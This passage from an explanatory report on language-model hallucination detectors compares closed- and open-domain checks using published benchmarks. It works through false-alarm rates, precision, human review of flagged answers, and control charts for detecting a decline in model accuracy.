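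By the theorem, such a detector exists exactly when a learner could eventually identify K among the candidate sets from the same true statements. One half of the proof builds such a learner from a detector. The learner rules out every candidate that lacks a true statement it has seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if that set were a language model's output, which eventually rules out the candidates that contain statements outside K. The first candidate left is K. Gold and Angluin had already shown that this kind of learning is impossible for most collections of candidates.

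A standard example from learning theory shows why. Suppose that either every statement on an endless list is true or only finitely many are, and that the language model can output every statement on the list. If the detector is shown the same few true statements over and over, it must eventually classify only those as true and flag the model as hallucinating. A new true statement can then show that the flag was premature. If all the statements are true, the examples can be ordered so that this happens again and again, and the detector never stops raising false alarms about a model that makes no errors.

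Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, the multiples of each whole number, but it doesn't work because the smallest number in the examples eventually identifies the set, so detection is possible. This error doesn't affect the proof.

The second theorem reaches a different result because the detector eventually sees every possible statement, labelled true or false. It reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the language model can output. This works for every countable collection of candidates. The detector never raises a false alarm, and its only mistakes are misses before the relevant false statement appears.

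Both theorems assume that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, and that time and computing power are unlimited. They leave out prompts and judge the model as a whole, counting it as hallucinating if it makes even one false statement. Every current chatbot would fail that standard. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make the negative result stronger, because real detection is messier.

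A detector that judged 95% of claims correctly could be very helpful and still fail the negative theorem's test, which requires it to be right about the whole model at every step after some point. The theorem therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy or a web search is useless. Neither theorem gives a false-alarm rate for individual answers. The positive theorem also assumes that the detector eventually sees every false statement with its label, while a practical detector has to judge unlabelled claims. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

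## Are false alarms rarer when the source text is given?

In a closed-domain check, the operator supplies a text, such as an article that the model had to summarize, and the detector decides only whether that text supports the answer. This removes several causes of false alarms that arise when checking an answer against the world at large, but the published comparisons are weaker evidence for a lower false-alarm rate than they first appear.

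### What an entailment check decides

A supplied text may entail (imply) a claim, contradict it or do neither. Suppose the text is "In March 2022, a new antenna added six metres to the Eiffel Tower, bringing it to 330 metres." This entails that the tower was 324 metres tall just before, although the reader has to subtract. It contradicts the claim that the new antenna brought the tower to 324 metres. It neither entails nor contradicts the claim that the tower is in Paris. A closed-domain check should pass the first claim and flag the other two, even though the last is true.

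Some detectors make this decision with an entailment model, which often can't read a long text in one go. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, a test of whether detectors can find errors in peer reviews of scientific papers, ran one such model by cutting each paper into chunks. The model estimated the probability that each chunk entailed a sentence from the review, and the sentence's support was the highest of these:

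support = max over chunks j of P(chunk j entails the sentence)

The detector flags the sentence if its support is below a threshold. This can cause false alarms when the evidence is spread across chunks. If one chunk gives the height added by the antenna as six metres and another gives the new height as 330 metres, neither chunk alone entails that the tower used to be 324 metres tall. A language model that reads the whole text at once can combine the two.

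### Which steps disappear?

| Step | When the detector has to find evidence | When the operator supplies the text |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer into claims | May drop a date or qualifier | Same risk |
| Restoring context | May attach "it" to the wrong thing | Same risk |
| Searching | May miss the evidence | Disappears if the judge reads the whole text |
| Choosing between sources | May pick a poor or outdated page | Disappears |
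| Dating the claim | May compare different years | Only dates within the text matter |
| Reading and inference | May misread or fail to combine facts | Same risk |
| Deciding what to do with unsupported claims | Some are true and some are false | All count as errors |

In the earlier illustration, five steps that each mishandled 2% of true claims produced a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Removing two of the steps would lower the rate to about 6% (1 − 0.98³). If 4.5% of claims are wrong and the detection rate is 80%, the share of flags that are right would rise from 28% to about 39%, which is a useful gain but still leaves most flags as false alarms.

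The last row of the table may matter more than the missing steps. An open-domain judge that finds no evidence has to leave the claim undecided, while a closed-domain judge that finds no support after reading the whole text can conclude that the claim is unsupported.

A judge can still misread the source text when it is given, and such errors can be hard to avoid in technical texts. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. The evidence might instead give the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The judge must then assume a weight and convert the units, even when it is given the passage.

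In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled how six models reasoned about the evidence on 281 medical claims. By its labels, GPT-5.4 drew conclusions that went beyond the evidence on 6.4% of the claims and Gemma 3 on 22.1%, for instance by treating evidence that did not contradict a claim as refuting it. A model that makes this mistake will raise false alarms even when given the right text. The percentages are approximate, because Claude's labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

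Vague wording also remains a problem. If a text reports that sales rose by 4% and the summary says they "rose sharply", a judge has to decide how much exaggeration to tolerate.

### Faithful answers can be false

A closed-domain check measures faithfulness to the supplied text, not truth. In the earlier example of Google's founding year, it should flag the correct answer because the text gives a different date. That flag is right for a faithfulness check, but it is a false alarm if the detector is used as an early warning about falsehood.

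In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked unsupported material in summaries by ten language models. They labeled an addition "benign" if common knowledge or reasoning supported it and a reader would accept it. On average across the models, 77% of summaries contained marked material, and 10% of all summaries had only benign additions. A detector that flagged every departure from the source would therefore raise a false alarm about truth in roughly one of every eight summaries it flagged. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 21% of all summaries had only benign additions. The summaries were unusually difficult, so these proportions would be different in ordinary use.

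When an answer copies an error from its source, a checker relying on that source misses the error rather than raising a false alarm. One sentence that Huang and colleagues checked gives "orthostatic hypotension" as another name for dizziness on standing. A clinician marked this as wrong because the term refers to a specific diagnosis, a drop in blood pressure. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when it had medical reference texts, but judged it supported when it had web pages, including one from UCLA Health that put the term in brackets after "feeling dizzy when standing up". If an operator had supplied the UCLA page as the source, a closed-domain checker could defensibly have passed the claim, and the false statement would have reached the user.

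### FaithBench and its disputed summaries

Detectors can perform poorly even when they are given the source. On FaithBench, twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, where 50% is chance. GPT-4 Turbo was the best. Most of the detectors are now several generations old.

The low scores partly result from how Bao and colleagues chose the summaries. They ran five popular detectors on a large collection and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Whenever detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, so these five were bound to score badly. However, detectors not used in the selection did little better, which suggests that the summaries were hard for detectors in general.

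A score near 50% can result mostly from missed errors rather than false alarms. GPT-4o's published balanced accuracy and F1 imply that it flagged only about 4% of the faithful summaries in this set and about 17% of the unfaithful ones.

People also found the summaries difficult to judge. The eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, first worked independently, and in some batches their agreement was no better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only for summaries they considered clearly faithful or clearly bad. Including the borderline cases lowered it to 0.58. Supplying the source text narrows the question, but some summaries remain hard to judge.

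### Medical answers with no settled source

Huang and colleagues make the most direct recent argument that open-domain checks are harder. Their main test used MedExpert, a set of language-model answers to 540 questions about mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had marked false statements in the answers. Software split the answers into 27,751 claims and searched 30.3 million medical passages for matches to each one. GPT-5.4 then used the ten best matches to classify the claim as supported, refuted, without evidence, or ambiguous because the passages conflicted.

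The clinicians had labelled sentences, so a sentence counted as flagged if any claim in it was flagged. Only 224 of the 10,174 sentences, or 2.2%, carried an error label. The precision in the next table follows from the published F1 and detection rate T:

precision = F1 × T / (2T − F1)

The false-alarm rate then follows from the number of correct and false sentences.

| Verdicts that raise a flag | Detection rate | F1 | Precision | False-alarm rate |
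|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 17.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 33.9% | 5.9% | 3.2% | 23% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 45.1% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 32% |

Flagging only refuted claims would produce about 680 flags, of which 38 would be correct. Under the broadest rule, a reviewer would read about 3,300 flagged sentences to find 101 errors. Flagging sentences at random would have a precision of 2.2%, so the broadest rule is only slightly better than chance.

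Huang and colleagues compare this with four sets of medical and scientific claims, where they find an F1 of up to 72.5% when only "refuted" counts as a positive. They describe the open-ended result as an order-of-magnitude collapse. But F1 depends on precision, which depends on prevalence, and the false-alarm rates show a different pattern.

| Dataset | Share labelled false | Known evidence in the collection | Detection rate | Precision | False-alarm rate |
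|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpert | 2.2% | Unknown | 17% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| MedExpert-gold | 38% | Unknown | 26% | 56% | 12% |
| SciFact | 21% | 90% | 81% | 57% | 17% |
| SciFact-Open | 32% | 81% | 79% | 67% | 18% |
| HealthVer | 18% | 42% | 38% | 40% | 12% |
| CovidFact | 68% | 14% | 34% | 95% | 4% |

In every row, only refuted claims count as flagged. MedExpert-gold contains the MedExpert sentences that clinicians originally marked as false. A second group of clinicians then corrected the labels.

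The detector raised false alarms on a smaller share of correct items in MedExpert than in either SciFact set. Its precision on MedExpert was still only a tenth of its precision on SciFact, mainly because false items were much rarer. With MedExpert's detection and false-alarm rates but SciFact's share of false items, precision would have been about 42%. With SciFact's rates and MedExpert's share of false items, it would have been only 10%. On CovidFact, precision was misleadingly high. Because most of the claims were false, 95% of the detector's flags were right, even though it missed two-thirds of the false claims.

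SciFact's false-alarm rate may overstate how often true claims are flagged. The scoring counts 416 of its 1,109 claims as correct although they are labelled "no evidence", and some of them may be false. A MedExpert sentence has more chances to be wrongly flagged than a single claim does, because it contains 2.7 claims on average and any of them can trigger a flag.

Huang and colleagues removed the small evidence collections that came with the four comparison sets and made the detector search the same 30.3 million passages as for MedExpert, so none of these tests was a closed-domain check. They call the results "semi-open-ended". The sets differ from MedExpert in how likely the evidence is to be in the collection, but also in prevalence, annotation method and the style of the claims. A short claim written from a research abstract is easier to match to evidence than a sentence of advice to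 a patient.

### Doubts about the medical labels

The MedExpert labels are uncertain enough to change the precision. When five clinicians reviewed the 225 sentences originally marked false, they upheld only 86. They reclassified the other 139 as correct, often because the original comment concerned an omission or was a general remark. The detector had flagged 22 of the 86 as refuted. If the 86 were the only real errors in MedExpert, precision would be about 3% instead of 5.6%.

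It could also be higher, because nobody rechecked the 9,950 sentences that the original clinicians had left unmarked, and some apparent false alarms there may be errors they missed. The five clinicians who corrected the labels also saw the verdicts and reasoning of six language models while they worked, so the corrected labels are not fully independent of the detectors under test.

The detection rate was still poor after the correction. On MedExpert-gold, GPT-5.4 caught 22 of the 86 errors and raised 17 false alarms on the 139 correct sentences. Those correct sentences were probably harder to judge than average, since a clinician had once thought each one wrong. Changing the judge mostly meant fewer missed errors but more false alarms, or the reverse. Mistral Small 3 caught 30 errors but raised 25 false alarms, while Gemma 3 caught seven and raised six. More reasoning effort did not improve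 GPT-5.4's detection rate, and replacing the medical passages with web searches lowered it to between 15% and 17%.

A correct flag may also have the wrong explanation. Under the broadest flagging rule, GPT-5.4 caught 48 of the 86 errors, but in ten of those cases its reason did not match the clinicians'.

### Checking peer reviews against the paper

Lin and colleagues ran a test closer to a true closed-domain check, in which statements in a peer review are compared with the one paper it discusses. They count a statement as a hallucination if the paper contradicts it or does not support it, but they exclude opinions about the paper's quality. In one real example, a reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3, when the paper said Phi-2.

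Two experts read 1,161 real reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found errors of this kind in 20 reviews, or 1.7%. Lin and colleagues then ran six detectors on the reviews. Two of the detectors were versions of Qwen3-32B, one of which they had trained further on reviews with artificial errors.

| Detector | Reviews with errors caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Precision |
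|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 | 0.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B with further training | 20 of 20 | 252 | 22.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with further training | 16 of 20 | 264 | 23.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 20 | 337 | 29.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 | 33.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 20 | 388 | 34.0% | 3.5% |

The further-trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 of 1,161 reviews and missed none of the known errors, which makes it useful as a first screen. But a person would have to read more than thirteen flagged reviews for each error found. Almost all of Claude Opus 4.7's flags were correct, but it missed three errors.

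Only 20 reviews contain errors, so the detection rates are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for Opus's 85% runs from 64% to 95%. Its false-alarm rate is based on 1,141 correct reviews and is more precise, with an interval from about 0.1% to 0.8%. This rate is strikingly low given that reviews in the collection average 27 sentences, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

Lin and colleagues sometimes gave the detectors the whole paper and sometimes only passages picked by a keyword search, and they do not specify which they used for the authentic reviews. They also cut off the training examples at 4,096 tokens, which is too short for most conference papers. If a detector received only part of the paper, some false alarms may have come from missing evidence. A long source can make it necessary to search for evidence, which a closed-domain check was supposed to avoid.

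Qwen3-32B, trained on artificial errors, looked much more precise when tested on such errors than it was on authentic reviews. In a test on reviews from the same conference, about half of which contained an inserted error, 87% of its flags were correct. The published scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 13% in that test. Even at that rate, its precision on the authentic reviews would have been only about 10%, because real errors were so rare. Separately, experts checked 200 flags that a trained detector raised on authentic reviews and confirmed 11.

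Some of those false alarms were for statements in which reviewers repeated the paper's own exaggerated claims. These statements reported the paper faithfully, but a detector that learns to recognize exaggeration from its wording can flag them without properly checking the source.

### Detectors built for supplied text

Lin and colleagues also tested four detectors designed to check text against a source. On single sentences, about a third of which had inserted errors, HHEM-2.1-Open did best. It caught 63% of the errors with a precision of 47%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 35%. RefChecker's precision was 34%, about the same as flagging sentences at random. A keyword search selected the passages from the paper that these detectors used, so poor selection may explain part of the result.

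GPT-5.2 did better, detecting 73% of errors with a false-alarm rate of about 16% on single sentences. But when it judged whole reviews, it flagged nearly three-quarters of those without an inserted error. After training on similar artificial errors, Qwen3-32B had a false-alarm rate of only about 3% on single sentences. The wide range suggests that a source does little to help a detector that cannot read long technical arguments or distinguish a factual statement from a criticism.

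### How far does the common claim hold?

Supplying the source text probably reduces missed errors. In the comparison sets that Huang and colleagues used, detection fell as the share of known evidence in the collection fell, from 81% on SciFact to 34% on CovidFact. The false-alarm rate did not rise in the same way. When evidence is missing, a judge that flags only refuted claims rarely flags anything.

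Providing the source text should reduce false alarms when an operator flags every unsupported claim. On CovidFact, where the collection held only 14% of the known evidence, this rule raised the detection rate from 34% to 76% but also raised the false-alarm rate from 4% to 40%. Every correct claim in that set has supporting evidence somewhere, so a judge given the right text could have passed it. The rule is therefore much more practical in a closed domain, provided that the operator wants to find departures from the source. If the operator wants to find falsehoods, the rule will still flag true claims that go beyond the source.

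Supplying a source text does not by itself make false alarms rare. A judge can still miss support that is there, as Pavlíček and colleagues found with their small evidence stores. On the same 1,161 peer reviews, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.3% to 34% depending on the detector. Open-domain and closed-domain tests have not shown nearly as large a difference once prevalence is taken into account, but a fair comparison would need to check the same claims with and without their source text.

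## What can human review of the flags add?

Whether or not a detector uses a source text, someone has to check which of its flags are right. This review removes false alarms from the results and, over time, shows whether the model has become less accurate. But reviewers have limited time and also make mistakes.

### How reviewing time limits the threshold

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked claims in articles that reported data. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including reading time. Semnani and colleagues' annotators, who compared facts across Wikipedia, needed 6.5 minutes per fact.

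Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day, 50 of them false, and each flag takes four minutes to check. The detection and false-alarm rates below are hypothetical.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Errors among them | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 135 | 40 | 9 hours |
| Medium | 60% | 4% | 68 | 30 | 4.5 hours |
| High | 40% | 1% | 30 | 20 | 2 hours |

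A team with 4.5 hours a day can read every flag at the medium threshold and find 30 errors. At the low threshold, it has time to read only half the flags, and it finds about 20 errors if it reads them in the order they arrive. If it reads from the highest score down, it finds 30, because it reads the same flags that the medium threshold would have raised. In practice, the time available determines the effective threshold, whatever the operator's setting.

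Doubling its hours would let the team find 10 more errors, but each would take 27 minutes to find, compared with 9 minutes for each of the first 30.

### Which flags should reviewers read first?

Reviewing flags in order of score finds the most errors per hour, but it gives a wrong drug dose no priority over a wrong tower height. An operator can instead rank answers by the chance that each is false multiplied by the harm it would do. If a wrong dose counts as ten times as harmful as a wrong height, a dose with a 20% chance of being false is reviewed before a height with a 60% chance (2.0 against 0.6). The harm weights are a matter of judgement, but the chances have to come from earlier reviews rather than from the score itself. If reviewers found that 20% of past flagged answers with a certain score were false, 20% is a fair estimate for the next one.

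Professional fact-checkers also have to choose which claims to check. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), they take up a claim only if they can check it, have the evidence and resources to do so, and expect it to spread widely. Several use software to find claims to consider. *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) reports a survey by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, of Arab organisations that had tried its tools. More than 25 organisations had used the tools, and 13 of the 15 that completed the survey said the tools sped up their work and made it easier to find claims that needed a check. Full Fact developed the tools and also wrote the report.

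The fact-checkers in *Show Me the Work* (2025) did not consider inaccuracies in a claim-finding tool a significant drawback. They may be less tolerant of false alarms from a falsehood detector, because they can often dismiss an unsuitable claim at a glance but would have to look up a plausible answer to confirm that the flag was wrong.

When reviewers read the most urgent flags first, the flags they read are no longer typical of all flags, so the precision among them is a poor estimate of the detector's overall precision. To estimate overall precision, the operator has to reserve part of the reviewing time, perhaps a tenth, for flags picked at random.

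### What evidence should reviewers see?

A reviewer needs the question, the whole answer and the date the model gave it. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of news reporting by AI systems, gives its human raters all of these so they judge a claim by what was known at the time. With the date, a reviewer can see that "324 metres" was correct in an answer from 2021. The whole answer also lets the reviewer notice errors the detector did not flag.

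In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the evidence matters too. In their experiment, 162 people judged AI-generated answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible false ones. One group could open the whole article, the second saw three passages that a keyword search had picked from it, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

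| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% | About 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 40% | About 2% |

The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. If a share w of the answers is wrong, the share of wrong answers that people catch is

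caught = 1/2 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 2w

with w at 0.3. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, yet people with explanations missed more than half of the errors, while people with passages rejected about one correct answer in six.

The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, but most explanations probably supported the answer. Participants could not have known about this instruction, because they were told that the explanation was a check by a different AI. In a review queue, the explanation would normally give reasons why the answer is false, because the detector has flagged it. Reviewers who trusted it too much would then confirm false alarms instead of missing errors. The experiment did not test this case, but it gives good reason to expect the problem.

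Passages seem better for short answers. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants each considered eight claims and either used the verdict or asked for more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Written explanations made no significant difference to either figure, perhaps because people could compare them with the evidence. Explanations did make people less likely to open the evidence. Of those without an explanation, 83% opened both evidence documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

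Even so, almost everyone opened some evidence, whereas only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite. Reviewers will therefore probably check flags more carefully if the queue shows the passage itself instead of a link. Participants also complained that they could not see where the evidence came from, and some judged its reliability by whether it contained statistics, so the queue should also show each source's name and date.

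The AI's stated certainty also influenced people, who used 63% of its high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. An operator can prevent this by hiding the score until reviewers have entered a verdict. Showing reviewers the case for the answer as well as the case against it might also help. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) proposed this after finding that people relied too much on a checker that was convincingly wrong.

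### How many confirmed errors are really errors?

Reviewers also raise false alarms. At the low threshold, 40 of the 135 daily flags (30%) are on false answers, the same share as in Irons and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers who judged those flags as the passages group judged its answers would confirm about 32 of the 40 errors but wrongly mark about 15 of the 95 correct answers as false, so nearly a third of the "confirmed errors" would be correct answers. At the rates for the whole article, that share would be a little under a quarter.

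Trained reviewers with several minutes per flag should do better than volunteers who spent half a minute. Still, the calculation supports having a second person check each confirmed error. With 47 confirmed errors a day, the second check takes about a third as long as the first review and removes many of the remaining false alarms.

### When should a reviewer record "cannot be determined"?

Some flags stay unsettled after an honest search. Pavlíček and colleagues have their program withhold a verdict in several situations that would also suit a human reviewer:

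- The evidence does not cover everything the claim asserts.
- Some passages support the claim and others refute it.
- The claim reports what somebody said, and the evidence does not establish who said it, what they said or when.

Conflicting pages need not leave a claim undecided if a reviewer can explain the conflict, for instance because one page is out of date.

In *NewsBench*, by contrast, raters mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark everything else true, including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement. This keeps them from unfairly marking a model's claims as errors, but it also means they mark false claims true when they can't find the evidence against them.

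The choice can change a detector's apparent precision. Suppose reviewers check 100 flags and find 30 false answers, 50 correct ones and 20 they cannot settle. Under the *NewsBench* rule, precision is 30%. It rises to 50% if the reviewers count unsettled answers as false, and to 37.5% (30 of 80) if they leave them out. An operator who records the 20 separately can report that precision lies between 30% and 50%, and can recheck those flags when new evidence appears.

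### How often do fact-checkers agree with a tool?

RealTiCheck, a tool from the University of California San Diego, checks claims against news from the past 24 hours. A language model writes five questions that challenge the claim and searches news sources chosen by the user. The tool takes the top ten results for each question, splits them into pieces, looks for evidence in each piece and combines what it finds into one verdict. Its makers want it to handle the easier claims so that professionals can spend their time on the harder ones.

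The researchers presented RealTiCheck at a computer security conference in November 2026. They ran it on 174 claims that fact-checkers had selected, all less than a day old. Seven professional fact-checkers reviewed the verdicts. The tool agreed with the professionals 87% of the time, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *New AI-powered Tool Aims to Support Professional Fact-Checkers*, which republished the university's announcement.

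Agreement of 87% leaves about 23 disagreements, which the announcement does not divide into false alarms and missed errors. If half of the claims were true, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero, if every disagreement was a missed error, to 26%, if every one was a false alarm. The agreement may also be too high if the professionals saw the tool's verdict before forming their own, because they would then have accepted some of its mistakes by trusting it too much. OpenAI's grader agreed with people on 75% of a different set of claims, so the two figures do not show which tool is better.

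RealTiCheck's verdict indicates only whether news sources support a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a reviewer should treat an unsupported claim as undecided.

### What happens when reviewers stop paying attention?

Irons and colleagues distinguish misuse, which is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, from disuse, which is rejecting it when it is right. Misuse of a detector means confirming its false alarms. Disuse often results from alarm fatigue, in which people who have seen many false alarms begin to dismiss new alarms without checking them. At the low threshold, 70% of flags would be wrong, and Axelsson thought even 50% was too many for most operators. His evidence came from industry, though, and may not apply equally to people whose whole job is to check flags.

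Alarm fatigue can also hide a decline in the model's accuracy. Suppose false answers rise from 5% to 7%, so the daily flags contain 56 errors instead of 40. If tired reviewers now dismiss a quarter of the flags unread, they confirm only 42 errors, and the model seems to have hardly changed.

The operator can detect this by adding answers known to be false to the queue. If reviewers used to confirm 90% of them and now confirm 65%, the reviewers have changed. The operator can test for misuse in the same way with answers known to be correct.

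### Do warnings make people distrust correct answers?

An operator could also show flags to users without waiting for a review. At the low threshold, that would put a warning on 95 correct answers a day.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a more general warning. They showed each of 419 people 18 questions with answers. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor falsehood and six a major one. For example, the genuine answer about the colour of the sun seen from space was white, the minor falsehood was pale violet and the major one neon green. With every answer, about half of the participants saw a note that responses might contain inaccurate information. All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

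| Answer | Average rating without warning | Average rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of genuine ones. Its effect was small, and people were still poor at spotting falsehoods. They recognized 32% of minor falsehoods with the warning and 25% without it.

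This result is encouraging for a general notice, but it does not show that false alarms are harmless. The note appeared with every answer, whereas a flag on a particular correct answer gives readers a reason to doubt that answer more than others, and may well lower their trust in it. Evidence on general warnings is also mixed. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by van der Meer and colleagues in which warnings reduced trust in authentic news.

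### User reports as a second source of flags

Users also flag answers by clicking "dislike" or reporting an error. These reports can catch errors that the detector missed, but many are false alarms. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment disliked 48% of the major falsehoods, 28% of the minor ones and 10% of the genuine answers, so dislikes had a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5% of a service's answers contained minor falsehoods and the rest were genuine, about one in eight dislikes would be on a false answer. Real users click far less often than people in an experiment, so the actual proportions could differ greatly.

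*Fact-check?* examined posts that users had asked Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, to check. Grok judged 51.4% of them true. Professional fact-checkers gave a true verdict to only 8.0% of 118,112 claims. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, but the size of the gap suggests that users and professionals choose different things to check. The professionals' share of true verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. So the proportion of correct items in a collection of reports depends heavily on who chose them.

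The number of reports is a poor measure of a model's error rate because reports also depend on how much attention an answer gets. Collections of claims chosen by experts do not match what ordinary users doubt, according to *What do people want to fact-check?* (2026), and on platforms that rely on volunteers, claims that attract little notice may never be checked. A false answer about a small town may go unreported for years, while a correct but surprising answer about a celebrity may draw hundreds of complaints.

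Reports are more useful in combination with a detector. At the low threshold, a flag alone means about a 30% chance that the answer is false. If the user also dislikes the answer, and the two signals are independent, the odds become

(1/19) × (0.80/0.10) × (0.28/0.10) ≈ 1.2

which corresponds to a chance of about 54%. Such answers belong near the top of the queue. The signals are probably not fully independent, since an unfamiliar but correct answer can mislead both the detector and the user, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

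### Detecting a change in the model

For an early warning about the model as a whole, the simplest signal is the flag rate, the share of all answers that the detector flags:

flag rate = pT + (1 − p)F

With T at 80% and F at 10%, a rise in false answers from 5% to 7% raises the flag rate from 13.5% to 14.9%. That 1.4-point increase is smaller than the two-point rise in errors, and it has to be distinguished from chance variation in a large number of false alarms.

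How many answers does it take to notice? If a rate changes from a to b, the number needed in each of the two periods is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which reports a change in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For the flag rate, n is about 9,700. If people checked every answer and compared the error rates directly, about 2,200 answers per period would be enough.

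Even a clear rise in the flag rate is ambiguous. If the model stays the same but the detector's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 11.5%, perhaps because users have started asking about recent events, the flag rate also reaches 14.9%.

| | Before | Model makes more errors | Detector raises more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of false answers | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 11.5% |
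| Flag rate | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Precision | 30% | 38% | 27% |
| Confirmed errors per 1,000 answers | 40 | 56 | 40 |

Human review of the flags can show whether the model or the detector has become worse. Precision rises from 30% to 38% if the model has become worse and falls to 27% if the detector has. If these are the only two explanations, a random sample of about 140 flags from the new period has an 80% chance of distinguishing 38% from 27%.

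A still better signal is the number of confirmed errors per 1,000 answers, which rises only in the first case. If reviewers check every flag and make no mistakes, detecting a rise from 40 to 56 takes about 2,800 answers per period. The detector flags about 400 of these, which take about 27 hours to check at four minutes each. Checking all 2,200 answers for the direct comparison would take about 147 hours. The most valuable thing review adds is probably that a small number of human verdicts makes an unreliable detector nearly as informative per answer as a full human check.

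The comparison assumes that the detection rate stays the same. If false answers rise to 7% but the new ones are harder to detect, so that T falls to 57%, the count of confirmed errors stays at 40. Reviewers would discover the change only by checking unflagged answers.

### Control charts and repeated testing

An operator will usually compare every new week with the past, and for this a control chart is more convenient than a series of separate tests. Control charts come from factory quality control. The operator plots a count each week and draws limits around its usual value, and a point outside the limits is a warning. With 1,000 answers a week and an average of 40 confirmed errors, the usual limits are

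40 ± 3√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 40 ± 18.6

A week with 59 or more confirmed errors then suggests that the model has got worse. If nothing has changed, a count falls outside the limits about once in 370 weeks. Limits this wide also delay the warning when the model does get worse. If the average rises to 56, the count has a little over a one-in-three chance of crossing the upper limit each week, so the warning takes about three weeks on average.

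For small, lasting changes, a cumulative-sum chart is often faster. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and each week adds the count x minus a reference value halfway between the old average and the one to detect:

new S = max(0, old S + x − 48)

After three weeks with 56 confirmed errors each, S reaches 24, although no single week would cross the limit of the ordinary chart. While the average stays at its old level, most weeks push S back towards zero. To choose the warning level for S, the operator simulates many weeks with no change in the average and finds a level that S rarely reaches.

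Limits this wide are necessary because every test can produce a false warning. If an operator ran a test at the 5% level every week on a model that never changed, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false warning in a year would be 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). Lowering that yearly chance to 5% would require a level of about 0.1% for each weekly test. Keeping the same 80% chance of detecting a real change would then take about 2.2 times as many answers. When reviewers check every flag, that is roughly 6,100 answers per period instead of 2,800.

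The formulas also assume that errors occur independently, which they often don't. When a news story leads thousands of users to ask the same question, one outdated fact can produce hundreds of false answers in a week. Limits based on how much past weekly counts varied account for this better than the formulas do.

Separate charts for each topic prevent a change in the mix of questions from looking like a change in the model, but they multiply the number of checks. Checking twenty topics weekly means 1,040 checks a year, and about three of them would give a false warning even with the wide limits.

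## Why do published detector scores say little about false alarms?

To predict how many false alarms a detector will raise, an operator needs its false-alarm rate and detection rate at a particular threshold. Papers on detectors commonly report AUROC or F1 instead, but detectors with very different false-alarm rates can have the same AUROC or F1. The labels and datasets used to compute these scores can also make them misleading.

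### What AUROC averages over

Plotting a detector's detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ T(F) dF

Here T(F) is the detection rate at the threshold where the false-alarm rate is F. AUROC is therefore the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each.

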